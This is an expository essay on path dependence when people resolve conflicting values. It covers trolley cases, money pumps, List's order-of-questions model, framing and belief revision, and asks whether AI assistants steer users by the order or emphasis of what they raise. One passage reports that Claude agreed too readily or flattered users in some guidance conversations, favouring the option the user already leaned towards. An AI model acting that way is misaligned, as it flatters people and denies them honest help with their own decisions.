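# Path dependence when AI helps people make their values consistent

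## Why inconsistent values can be made consistent in more than one way

People often hold values that conflict, and they can usually resolve the conflict in more than one way. Which way they choose may depend on the order in which they consider the questions involved. A process is path-dependent when its result varies with the order of its steps. Philosophers and decision researchers have long studied path dependence in people's values. It now also matters in practice because many people think through personal decisions with an AI assistant, and an assistant that raises the questions also sets their order.

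The trolley problem in moral philosophy is a simple example. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Judith Jarvis Thomson developed these cases in 1976 and 1985 from an example Philippa Foot published in 1967. Most people judge the two cases very differently. Di Nucci, in *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*, cites a survey by Marc Hauser in which around 90% of respondents thought it permissible to act in Switch, but only around 10% in Push.

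Now take a person who accepts three judgments:

- Diverting the trolley in Switch is permissible.
- Pushing the man in Push is impermissible.
- The two cases do not differ morally, so either both acts are permissible or neither is.

None of these three judgments directly contradicts another, and someone could hold all three for years without noticing a problem. But if diverting is permissible and the cases do not differ, then pushing is permissible too, which the person denies. Philosophers call judgments implicitly inconsistent when together they imply both a claim and its denial. The person can make these judgments consistent by giving up any one of the three.

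Philosophers have defended each way of resolving the inconsistency. Some deny that the cases are alike, often by appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which permits a person to cause some harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good but not as the means to it. The workman's death in Switch is a side effect, while in Push the bystander uses the man to stop the trolley. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can accept that the cases are alike and approve of pushing the man. Thomson eventually rejected the judgment that turning the trolley in Switch is permissible. In a 2008 paper, she imagined a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself. She argued that morality does not require him to die for five strangers, but that if he would not sacrifice himself, he cannot decently sacrifice the workman. She thought the same held when he could not turn the trolley onto himself.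 Di Nucci agrees with her and concludes that there is no trolley problem left to solve.

Logic doesn't favour any of these ways out over the others. A rule of changing as little as possible doesn't help either, since each way out gives up exactly one judgment. A person may be surer of one judgment than of another, which is a reason to keep it, but that reason comes from the person, not from logic. Further argument may also rule out some options without settling which of the rest to choose. Peter Singer, quoted at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, traces the stronger reaction to Push to human evolution, because people have long been able to kill at close quarters but could not divert trolleys until recently. He sees no moral importance in that history. Someone who is convinced by Singer has a reason to treat the cases alike, but still has to choose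 between permitting both acts and forbidding both.

### What is in conflict, and who settles it

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) treats values as goals that hold across situations and whose importance is relative to that of other values. A person may value both career and family but care somewhat more about one. A preference is narrower and ranks one option above another, such as one job over another. Values are incoherent, or inconsistent, when they involve a set of judgments or preferences that a person cannot hold together without breaking a rule of logic or rational choice. A repair is a change that makes the set consistent, and an endpoint is the consistent set at which a process of reflection stops. The trolley example has three endpoints, and the one a person reaches also affects their judgments about other cases. Someone who comes to accept the doctrine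 of double effect, for example, will apply it to doctors and soldiers too.

Three claims about a case like this are easily confused. The first, that the judgments can be made consistent in several ways, is a fact about the judgments, and the trolley example is enough to establish it.

The order in which someone considers moral questions can also determine which consistent view they reach. Suppose someone is inclined to approve of diverting the trolley, to condemn pushing, and to agree that the two cases do not differ morally. They take questions as they come and treat every answer as settled. If they first approve of diverting and then agree that the cases do not differ, they must accept that pushing is permissible. If they first condemn pushing and then agree that the cases do not differ, they must accept that diverting is wrong. If they judge both cases before anyone raises the comparison,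 they must accept that the cases differ. Few people are this rigid, though. Someone who is certain that pushing is wrong and only half convinced that diverting is permissible may give up the second judgment whatever the order, and then the order makes no difference even though several consistent views are possible.

The last claim is that someone else sets the order. Often nobody does, and a person happens to read about one case before the other. But a facilitator, meaning a person or AI system that helps someone think through a conflict but isn't asked to decide it, has to raise something first, even with no view about the answer. Steering is a facilitator's influence on which endpoint the person reaches, whether or not anybody intends it. Evidence that people's answers depend on order is therefore not yet evidence that AI assistants steer them. A facilitator could also steer in other ways,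 such as through emphasis.

### Why people want consistency

The simplest reason to make judgments consistent is that inconsistent ones are no use as a guide. A person can derive from the three trolley judgments both that pushing is permissible and that it is not, which does little to help them decide whether to push. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, many moral philosophers want a theory to be "uniquely action-guiding", and a theory that recommends incompatible actions fails that test.

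A more direct argument against inconsistent preferences is that acting on them can lose a person money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates this with a job offer from 1955. A candidate can have a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). When the difference in pay is small, the candidate chooses by prestige, and so prefers A to B and B to C. When it is large, the candidate chooses by pay, and so prefers C to A. These preferences form a cycle. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

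One objection is that someone who foresaw the dean's scheme would not accept every swap, and Gustafsson agrees. In a simpler version, only the last swap costs money. A candidate who knows the three offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one. Anyone holding B at that point will pay to get A back, so moving from C to B means ending up with A and less money. The candidate prefers C to that, so stops at C, and the scheme fails.

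A cleverer dean can exploit even a candidate who plans ahead by changing the sequence of offers. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep their current contract, A, for a $20 fee and receive no more offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, and if they refuse again, C. A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps A for free. But the candidate prefers C to A, so they would accept the last offer. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A less $20, so a candidate who prefers A to B by more than $20 will pay, despite knowing the whole scheme. Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump and extends it to a version in which the loss exceeds a million dollars.

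Gustafsson criticizes the circle of preferences, not the individual choices, since each choice is sensible given those preferences. If the argument works, the candidate has a reason to break the circle, but no reason to reverse one preference rather than another. Each possible reversal puts a different job first. Reversing the preference for C over A gives the ranking A, B, C. Reversing the preference for A over B gives B, C, A, and reversing the preference for B over C gives C, A, B.

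### Whether an inconsistency needs repair

Real people do not seem to lose much money this way. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched the research literature and found 107 articles on the subject, but no demonstration of anyone being continually exploited through circular choices. They also point out that consistency does not guarantee good sense. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that a similar belief in South Africa's Mbeki government led to about 330,000 deaths. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does not, is incoherent because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but is far better off.

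The lack of real victims does not undermine Gustafsson's argument, which concerns what would happen to a person in some possible situation, but it does weaken the practical case for consistency. Some evidence does link consistency to wealth. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large experiment that tested how far people's choices were consistent with maximizing any single set of preferences. People whose choices were one standard deviation more consistent had 15–19% more household wealth. This association does not establish that consistency makes people richer, and economic choices may be a poor guide to moral ones. On this evidence, a person has little reason to look for every inconsistency for the sake of profit. The stronger reason to resolve an inconsistency is to get guidance, and it applies when a decision depends on the conflicting judgments.

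Another objection is that the conflict may be real, and that someone who removes it then overlooks something. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who felt that he ought to join the fight against the Germans, who had killed his brother, but also that he ought to stay with his mother, who had no other consolation, and he could not do both.

Yet the student is not contradicting himself. He believes he ought to leave, but he does not believe it is false that he ought to stay. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. The student's two obligations are consistent by this definition, since he could have met both in a world without the war. A contradiction follows only if we add two principles: that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that a person can do whatever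 he ought to do. Together, these imply that the student can both leave and stay, which is false. Philosophers have again resolved this in different ways. Bernard Williams rejected the first principle, and E. J. Lemmon rejected the second. Others, such as Earl Conee, deny that anyone ever faces two such duties at once.

Williams and Marcus argued that these conflicts are real because of what people feel afterwards. Whichever way the student chooses, he will appropriately feel guilt or remorse, which suggests that he has done wrong either way. Critics reply that the feeling might be regret. An army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will bitterly regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the student should feel remorse assumes that he has done wrong, which is the point at issue. This reply weakens the argument from feeling but leaves open whether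 such conflicts exist. Whether or not they do, the student can keep both commitments and decide which comes first this time, so a pull between two commitments is not in itself an inconsistency. A helper who treated his distress as a logical fault would be pressing him to give up a commitment he could have kept.

### Reflective equilibrium, and what people ask of AI assistants

The best-known method for repairing inconsistent moral views is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the idea in the 1950s for rules of reasoning. People amend a rule when it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule they will not amend. John Rawls brought the method to ethics in 1971. A person starts from considered judgments, made calmly and with decent information, looks for principles that would account for them, and then adjusts judgments and principles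 until they agree. Because the person can revise either one, the method allows several endpoints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" might affect where the person ends up.

Rawls was thinking of a philosopher working alone, but many people now do something looser in conversation with an AI. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Ethics and spirituality were among the nine topics, but health, careers, relationships and money made up about three quarters of the total. Anthropic did not count how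 many of these conversations involved a conflict of values, though decisions about jobs and partners often do. It found that Claude agreed too readily or praised too much in 9% of the guidance conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. An assistant that does this favours whichever way of resolving a conflict the user was already leaning towards.

An Elon University poll, reported by Newsday in 2026, found that 27% of Americans take personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots. Nearly 60% of the regular users in this group found chatbots very or moderately helpful for personal decisions. A human resources executive near Kansas City uploaded a statement of his values and his personality assessment results, and used the resulting "personal coach" to check big decisions and suggest questions he should be asking himself. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions*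 (2026), one survey respondent mentions "current personal dilemmas" and another wants "a neutral perspective without feeling judged". *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) found Reddit users describing similar uses, including reflection on moral and religious questions.

Some users go further and hand the moral judgment over entirely. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. More often, users ask for help with thinking. Rahman and colleagues describe someone with a better-paid job offer in another city, whose partner would rather stay. The person asks a language model what to consider, and the model lists considerations on both sides and leaves the choice open. But it still selects which considerations to raise and how to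 frame them, and it may spend most of its answer on the career or on the relationship.

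## How the order of questions decides the answer

Someone who answers moral questions in the order they come up, and treats every answer as settled, can end up with any of three views about the trolley cases. Christian List, a political scientist and philosopher, worked out the general conditions under which this happens. He was mainly interested in groups such as courts and governments, and set out his model in a working paper, *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002), followed by a published article with the same title (List, 2004). *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) then applied the model to one person making up their mind.

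### The procedure

The model starts with a set of propositions. A person's initial disposition on each one is the judgment they would make if they considered it by itself. People can have initial dispositions on questions they have never thought about. They can also lack a view on a proposition, accepting neither it nor its denial.

A decision path is the order in which the person considers the propositions. This usually means order in time, but Gold and List also let it represent how prominent each consideration is in the person's mind, or how much weight it gets. On that reading, a facilitator who stresses one consideration changes the path even without raising it first.

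The person also needs a way to handle conflicts between a new question and earlier answers. Under the modus ponens rule, they accept whatever their earlier judgments entail and overrule their disposition on the new question. (Modus ponens is the inference from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q".) The full procedure goes as follows, where Φ is the set of judgments accepted so far:

1. Start with Φ empty.
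2. Take the next proposition on the path, φ, and check whether Φ entails φ or its denial.
3. If Φ entails φ, add φ. If Φ entails the denial of φ, add the denial. The initial disposition makes no difference in either case.
4. If Φ entails neither, follow the initial disposition. Add φ if the person is disposed to accept it, and otherwise leave Φ as it is.
5. Repeat until the path ends.

The person never adds anything that contradicts Φ, so the final set is consistent whatever the order of the questions. The person therefore can't tell from its consistency whether another order would have produced a different set.

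### Six orders, three endpoints

Someone disposed to accept all three trolley judgments can consider Switch, Push and the comparison between them in six orders.

| Order of questions | What the first two answers entail | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, Push, comparison | The cases differ | Divert, but do not push |
| Push, Switch, comparison | The cases differ | Divert, but do not push |
| Switch, comparison, Push | Pushing is permissible | Both acts are permissible |
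| Comparison, Switch, Push | Pushing is permissible | Both acts are permissible |
| Push, comparison, Switch | Diverting is wrong | Neither act is permissible |
| Comparison, Push, Switch | Diverting is wrong | Neither act is permissible |

Any two of the three judgments are compatible, but together they rule out the third, so the person always accepts the first two and gives up the last. The order of the first two makes no difference, so each endpoint results from exactly two orders. A facilitator who wanted the person to approve of pushing would only have to ask about Push last. If the facilitator picked the order at random, the person would reach each endpoint with a probability of one third.

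The same holds for any larger set of judgments that are inconsistent together but become consistent if the person drops any one of them. With ten such judgments, the person keeps the first nine and gives up the tenth.

When several conflicts overlap, the order can also affect how much a person gives up. In an example from List, someone is inclined to accept five judgments about compulsory national service:

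- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- If they should be free to do so, national service is not justifiable.
- National service reduces youth crime.
- If it reduces youth crime, it is justifiable.
- National service is justifiable.

If the person considers the two judgments about freedom first, they conclude that national service is not justifiable. They still accept that it reduces crime, so they have to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If they consider the two judgments about crime first, they conclude that national service is justifiable and deny that young people should be free to decide their own plans. The person gives up two of the original five judgments in the first order and only one in the second. Someone who follows the modus ponens rule is therefore not looking for the smallest change, and may give up more judgments than necessary.

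### When the order can matter

The procedure is path-dependent on a proposition if taking the questions in one order leads the person to accept it and taking them in another leads them to accept its denial. By List's first theorem, this happens if and only if the person's initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about the proposition. That means one consistent set of judgments they are disposed to accept entails the proposition, and another consistent set entails its denial. This includes the special case where they are disposed to accept both the proposition and its denial. In the example, the judgment about Switch and the judgment that the cases do not differ together entail that pushing is permissible, but the person is also disposed to judge that pushing is impermissible.

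Constructing two paths is enough to prove that implicit inconsistency leads to path dependence. The first path presents the members of the first set, then the disputed proposition. Because the set is consistent, the person accepts every member without conflict and must then accept the proposition. The second path starts with the second set instead, and the same reasoning leads the person to deny the proposition.

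The proof in the other direction starts from two paths with opposite results. On any path, a person accepts a proposition either because they were disposed to or because earlier judgments entailed it. Those earlier judgments have the same two possible origins, so tracing them back eventually leaves only initial dispositions. Some set of dispositions therefore entails the proposition that the person accepted on the first path. This set is consistent because the procedure keeps all accepted judgments consistent. By the same reasoning, the second path yields a consistent set of dispositions that entails the proposition's denial, so the person's dispositions are implicitly inconsistent.

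A second theorem connects path dependence to a lack of deductive closure. A person's dispositions are deductively closed if the person is disposed to accept everything that follows from any consistent set of judgments they are disposed to accept. If, for every proposition in question, the person is disposed to accept either it or its denial but never both, then the procedure is path-dependent on a proposition if and only if that proposition or its denial follows from a consistent set of the person's other judgments and the person is not disposed to accept it.

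If some of the person's judgments entail a proposition and others entail its denial, they can't accept both conclusions, so there is at least one they don't accept. Conversely, if their judgments entail a proposition they don't accept, they must accept its denial, which conflicts with those judgments. In the trolley example, the person's judgments about Switch and the comparison entail that pushing is permissible, but they don't accept this.

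People can easily check whether they have accepted both a claim and its plain denial. Implicit inconsistency is much harder to check for, because they have to work out what their judgments imply in combination. For judgments built from 20 yes-or-no questions, a brute-force check covers more than a million combinations of answers. Gold and List conclude that even a careful person may not know that their judgments conflict. On this account, the order of questions can influence people who are neither careless nor confused.

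### The disease problem

Gold and List use the model to explain an experiment on framing, the effect of wording on choice. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the sure programme. A second group had the same options, described in terms of deaths. With the sure programme, 400 people would die, and with the gamble there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

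The share choosing the sure programme fell from 72% to 22%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have chosen differently under the other wording.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and seek it when they look like losses. Gold and List instead attribute two principles to the person. The first is that it is not worth risking saving no one when another programme is certain to save some people. The second is that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death when another programme offers a chance that no one will die. Each principle sounds reasonable, and they don't contradict each other in general. But the sure programme saves 200 people for certain and condemns 400 to certain death, so the first principle favours it and the second favours the gamble.

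The wording then determines which principle a person reaches first. Someone who reads about people being "saved" notices that the sure programme is certain to save some people and the gamble may save none, so they apply the first principle and choose the sure programme. If the wording is instead about people who will "die", the reader notices that some people are certain to die under the sure programme and that the gamble may lead to no deaths, so they apply the second principle and choose the gamble. In both cases, the person stops once they have an answer, without considering the other principle.

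In the disease problem, the person doesn't know there was a conflict, whereas in the trolley example they face all three questions and know what they have given up. If the person in the disease problem kept making their views consistent, they would have to reject the principle they encountered second, and the wording would have changed a general moral view as well as one choice.

The experiment fits this account but doesn't establish it. Tversky and Kahneman did not test whether the students held the two principles, and no student saw both wordings, so none could reverse a choice. Gold and List's explanation has the advantage of covering cases without risk, such as people judging beef differently when it is labelled 75% lean rather than 25% fat. Gold and List also extend it to preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another.

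The students may also not have been inconsistent. Sarah Fisher, of University College London, argues that many apparent framing effects may not be irrational, partly because people may not recognize that two descriptions are equivalent. A student who reads that 200 people will be saved may not realize that the other 400 are certain to die. If so, the student has overlooked a fact but does not yet hold conflicting judgments.

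### Whether a presentation really sets the order

Gold and List separate two conditions for a framing effect. The logical condition is that two paths lead to opposite answers, and the theorem establishes when this happens. The empirical condition is that two ways of presenting the problem lead people to follow those two paths. A person can meet the first condition without the second, for example if they always think about deaths first, whatever the wording, so that the conflict in their principles never shows.

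There may also be paths that nobody would follow. Suppose someone has already decided that national service is not justifiable, but accepts that it would be if it reduced youth crime. To stay consistent, they must now conclude that it does not reduce youth crime, whatever they previously believed about the evidence. Deriving a fact from a moral view seems perverse, but Gold and List do not rule out that people sometimes do it, and they left the empirical condition for further research.

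Psychologists have since tested query theory, which holds that wording affects choices by changing what people think of first and what they then retrieve from memory. In *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025) combined results from 27 papers and found that wording changed the order in which considerations came to mind by about a third of a standard deviation. When experimenters manipulated that order, the effect of wording on choice shrank from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39.

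These results are good evidence that presentation affects order and that order affects choice. But the first effect is modest, and much of the framing effect remained when experimenters changed the order. Either the wording also affects choice in other ways, or people can't fully suppress the order it suggests. The results also don't show why early considerations matter. In query theory, they matter because of attention and memory, while in Gold and List's model the person reasons from earlier judgments and feels bound by what follows from them. The choice alone can't distinguish these explanations, because someone who had forgotten the arguments for the gamble would choose the same way as someone who had reasoned their way out of it.

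### Other rules and other kinds of choice

The theorems depend on the modus ponens rule, which people don't have to follow. List thinks the rule is most plausible where earlier decisions carry special weight, as when courts follow precedent or a government would lose credibility by going back on a commitment. The rule also makes sense if the earlier questions are more fundamental. A person thinking over their own values often has neither reason to keep an earlier answer.

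The obvious alternative is the modus tollens rule, under which the person keeps their disposition on the new question and revises something they accepted before. In the trolley example, they would always keep the last judgment. Suppose they have approved of diverting and agreed that the cases do not differ, and then condemn pushing. They must withdraw one of the first two answers, but the rule doesn't specify which. Whether they always withdraw the first or always withdraw the second, each endpoint again results from two of the six orders, so the final view still depends on the order. The dependence disappears only if they choose on some other basis, for instance by always giving up the judgment they are least sure of.

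den Haan (2015), in *The Logic of Framing*, also keeps the idea of a decision path but makes the reasoning non-monotonic, meaning that a person can withdraw a conclusion when they learn more. den Haan argues that responding to the wording can sometimes be perfectly reasonable. This suits a person who draws a provisional conclusion from the information in front of them better than a rule that makes each answer final.

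Economists had already studied path dependence in choices between options. In 1973, Charles Plott examined a condition called path independence. Suppose someone divides the options into groups, chooses from each group, and then chooses among the winners. Path independence requires the result to be the same as choosing from all the options at once. In symbols, if C(S) is what they choose from a set S, then C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

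The job candidate with circular preferences, who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, has no stable choice of this kind. If the candidate compares two contracts and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B.

Gold and List point out that this kind of path dependence is a special case of the kind they describe, if each pairwise choice is treated as a judgment that one option is better than another. To keep the ranking consistent, a candidate who has accepted that A is better than B and that C is better than A must accept that C is better than B, despite being disposed to prefer B to C. List's model also covers the reasons behind rankings, such as a principle about certain death.

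In groups, the order of questions can decide the answer even when every member's views are consistent. List gives the example of a government of three ministers who all oppose higher taxes. They agree that raising spending on education, health care and defence would require higher taxes, but that raising it on only two of them would not. Each minister supports a different two of these increases, so each increase has a majority of two to one. If the vote on taxes comes first, the government rules out a tax rise, approves more money for education and health care, and has to refuse it for defence. If the vote on taxes comes last, the government approves all three increases and is then committed to a tax rise that every minister opposes. List proves that no method of combining members' views can always avoid this dependence on order if it allows every consistent combination of views, gives each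 member equal weight and settles every question. Unlike such a group, an individual can avoid it by making their own judgments consistent and drawing out what follows from them.

### Where setting the order gives no power

If a person's dispositions are consistent and deductively closed, every path leads to the same result, so whoever sets the order can't influence the result that way. If the dispositions are consistent but the person has not drawn out all their implications, the order can determine whether they reach an answer, but it can't turn an answer into its opposite. For example, someone might approve of diverting the trolley and think the cases do not differ, but have no view on pushing. If Push comes last, they conclude that pushing is permissible. If it comes first, they leave it open and never reach that conclusion unless someone returns to the question.

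List notes that to steer deliberately, an agenda-setter also needs enough information and computing power to find the path that leads to the outcome they want. This is trivial with three trolley judgments, but could be very hard with dozens of connected judgments, some of which the person has never voiced. A facilitator without this knowledge can still affect the result, even if they can't reliably choose it.

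The model also simplifies how people think. It treats acceptance as all or nothing, which List finds more plausible for moral claims than for factual ones. It also assumes that initial dispositions stay fixed, so thinking about Push never makes diverting the trolley seem worse in itself. If considering one case does change how another seems to people, their answers can depend on the order of the questions even when no earlier judgment entails a later one. Order effects in moral judgment therefore don't by themselves show that people reason as List's model describes.

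Finally, the model assumes that the person sees every implication of what they have accepted so far. This is hard to reconcile with the failure to see implications that makes their dispositions inconsistent. A less perceptive person might answer all three trolley questions according to their dispositions, in any of the six orders, without noticing the conflict. If a helper then points it out, the modus ponens rule does not specify what to give up, because the person has already accepted all three judgments.

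## Repairing all conflicts at once instead of one by one

Order matters in List's procedure because the person takes the questions one at a time and never reopens an answer. A natural alternative is to collect all the judgments first, then look for the consistent set that changes them least. This comparison doesn't depend on which judgment came first, but it does depend on how change is measured. Reasonable measures can lead to different results even with only three preferences.

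### Three smallest repairs of one cycle

Suppose someone has the same circular preferences as the job candidate but can also say how strong each preference is. They prefer A to B with strength 3, B to C with strength 2, and C to A with strength 1. Each of the six possible rankings of the three options reverses at least one of these preferences.

| Ranking | Preferences it reverses | Total strength reversed |
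|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 2 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 3 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 3 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 4 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 5 |

The simplest measure of change is the number of reversals. The first three rankings tie on that measure, and each puts a different option first, so the person can't decide what to choose by counting reversals.

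Adding up the strengths of the reversed preferences, instead of counting them, breaks the tie. The ranking with the smallest total is A, then B, then C, which reverses only the weakest preference, with strength 1. Voting theorists call this rule Kemeny optimization. In a single cycle, the result depends only on which preference is weakest, because every other ranking reverses a stronger one. The ranking would be the same if the person preferred A to B with strength 30.

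### Fitting scores to the preferences

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a different method, which goes by the name HodgeRank. It gives each option a score, s, and looks for scores whose differences come as close as possible to the stated strengths. In the example, it minimizes

(s_A − s_B − 3)² + (s_B − s_C − 2)² + (s_C − s_A − 1)².

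The three score differences must add up to zero, since each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The stated strengths add up to 6, so the fit has to remove 6 in total. The sum of the squared changes is smallest when the fit removes 2 from each strength. That leaves A ahead of B by 1, B level with C, and C behind A by 1, so A ranks first and B and C tie for second.

B and C tie even though the person preferred B to C by 2, because the method also uses indirect evidence. The person preferred A to B by 3 and C to A by 1, which together suggest that C is better than B by 4. This evidence runs through two comparisons, so it gets half the weight of the direct one, and half of 4 cancels the direct preference of 2.

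So two methods that are both meant to make the least change rank B and C differently. Both put A first here, which is enough for someone who only has to pick one option, but in other cases their first choices differ too. With strengths of 3, 6 and 2, reversing the weakest preference still puts A first, while least squares puts B first. When the data cover every pair with equal weight, least squares gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each option's wins and losses. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin on how far this ranking and Kemeny's can differ. The only constraint is that each method must put the other's first choice above the other's last choice.

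Squaring the changes is also a choice. It penalizes one large change more than several small ones, so it spreads the change around the cycle. Jiang and colleagues also consider adding up the absolute changes, which makes the result less sensitive to extreme values. In the example, this measure doesn't distinguish between the options, because suitable scores for any of the six rankings give a total change of 6, as does a three-way tie.

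The method also allows a separate weight for each comparison. Jiang and colleagues write that their choice of weights is "not intended to be rigid", and that weights could reflect how important each comparison is. If the comparison between C and A counts four times as much as the others, the least-squares ranking becomes C, A, B, even though the person's stated preferences and their strengths haven't changed.

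Even the strengths depend on how someone measures them. Jiang and colleagues turned Netflix users' ratings of six films into pairwise comparisons in three ways, then ranked the films using each set of comparisons. The film *Witness* came second when they averaged the differences between ratings, first when they used ratios, and third when they recorded only which film each user rated higher.

HodgeRank does at least measure how much inconsistency it has removed. It splits the strengths 3, 2 and 1 into a part that fits a ranking (1, 0 and −1) and a part that runs round the cycle (2, 2 and 2). The squares of the original strengths sum to 14 and those of the circular part to 12, so the cycle accounts for about 86% of the total. Jiang and colleagues argue that when the circular part is large, there is no reason to think the ranking is more informative than the cycle. On that view, this person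 may have no ranking worth recovering, and a helper who presented "A first, B and C tied" as what they really preferred would overstate the result.

### What counts as one judgment

People can't always attach strengths to moral judgments, so logicians often start from maximal consistent subsets. A consistent subset of someone's judgments is maximal if adding any omitted judgment would make it inconsistent. The three trolley judgments have three such subsets, each leaving out one judgment.

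The national service example is more revealing. The five judgments (two about freedom, two about crime, and the judgment that national service is justifiable) have four maximal consistent subsets. The person can reach them by giving up:

- the judgment that young people should be free to decide
- the judgment that this freedom would rule out national service
- the judgments that national service is justifiable and that it reduces crime
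- the judgments that national service is justifiable and that reducing crime would justify it

All four are minimal in the sense that the person gives up nothing they could have kept. But the person gives up one judgment in each of the first two and two in each of the last two. If "least change" means giving up the fewest judgments, only the first two qualify, and both imply that national service is justifiable.

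That result depends on which judgments are on the list. The judgment that national service is justifiable already follows from the two judgments about crime. If the person holds it only for that reason, it arguably shouldn't count separately. Without it, four judgments remain, and giving up any one of them restores consistency. Two of these repairs imply that national service is justifiable and two imply that it isn't, so counting no longer settles whether it is. A facilitator who writes down a person's values before checking them for conflicts has to decide whether to list such conclusions, and may not notice that this decision affects the answer.

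### Belief revision

Researchers in belief revision have studied this choice since the 1980s. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the field's standard model, known as AGM, in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the model came partly out of attempts to formalize changes in norms, such as legal codes.

Suppose someone wants to stop believing a claim p. Deleting p may not be enough, because their other beliefs may still imply it. AGM starts with every maximal subset of their beliefs that doesn't imply p. A selection function picks the best of these subsets, and the person keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. If the function always selects a single subset, the person loses as little as possible, but the choice may be arbitrary. Selecting all the subsets avoids favoring any of them, but the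 person may lose a great deal. The function can also select several subsets without selecting all of them.

Another version of the theory ranks beliefs by entrenchment, which is how reluctant the person is to give them up. When something has to go, the least entrenched beliefs go first. The two versions are equivalent, provided the selection function always picks the best subsets according to a consistent (transitive) ranking. In both, the person supplies the ranking, and the theory specifies only how to use it coherently.

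Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by their explanatory power and informational value, so that people would normally give up a single factual claim before a law of nature. This ranking is less convincing for values, because someone who is certain that pushing the man is wrong may reasonably keep that verdict and reject a general principle that conflicts with it. The same problem arises in formal models of reflective equilibrium when they weigh principles against particular judgments.

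Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, apply this approach to preferences. In their main example, a person who prefers A to B and B to C learns that they must now prefer C to A, perhaps because of a moral commitment. Keeping both old preferences would create a cycle. If preferring A to B matters more to them, the new ranking is C, A, B. If preferring B to C matters more, it is B, C, A. If the two matter equally, the person gives up both and keeps only the preference for C over A.

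This is the same cycle as before, but none of the three outcomes puts A first. The preference for C over A was the weakest of the three and the obvious one to reverse until someone gave it priority. Haret and Wallner aim to ensure that a person's choices in different revisions fit a single ranking of comparisons, but they don't claim to identify the right choice.

### Why one batch is not enough

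Someone who repairs all their conflicts at once will usually have to do it again, because new considerations come up. In AGM, a revision always adds the new belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) explains a common rule for repeated revisions, under which the later of two contradictory pieces of information prevails. Someone who accepts a claim and later its denial therefore ends up believing the denial, but would have ended up believing the claim had they accepted the two in the opposite order.

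Even when two new judgments are compatible with each other, the result may depend on their order and on whether they are adopted together. Suppose someone is firmly convinced that Switch and Push do not differ morally, but has no view on either case. If they first approve of diverting and later condemn pushing, they may keep the conviction and withdraw their approval of diverting. In the opposite order, they may keep the conviction and withdraw their condemnation of pushing. If they adopt both judgments together, and new judgments always take priority over old ones, they have to give up the conviction.

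Whether someone accepts several claims as a single combined claim or as separate claims can also affect later revisions. Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, discuss a circuit containing an adder and a multiplier. An engineer comes to believe that both work, then learns that the multiplier doesn't. If the engineer had accepted the single claim "both work", the rule that later information prevails would cancel the whole claim, including the part about the adder. If the engineer had accepted two claims at the same time, the belief about the adder could survive. Chandler and Booth find the second treatment plausible and develop a revision method that allows it.

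One way to avoid path dependence is to keep a record of every original judgment, including those the person has given up, and repair the full list again whenever something new arrives. The result then depends only on the list and the method. But this is demanding, because people would have to reopen settled questions each time and remember how sure they were before they changed their minds.

### When the order of steps makes no difference

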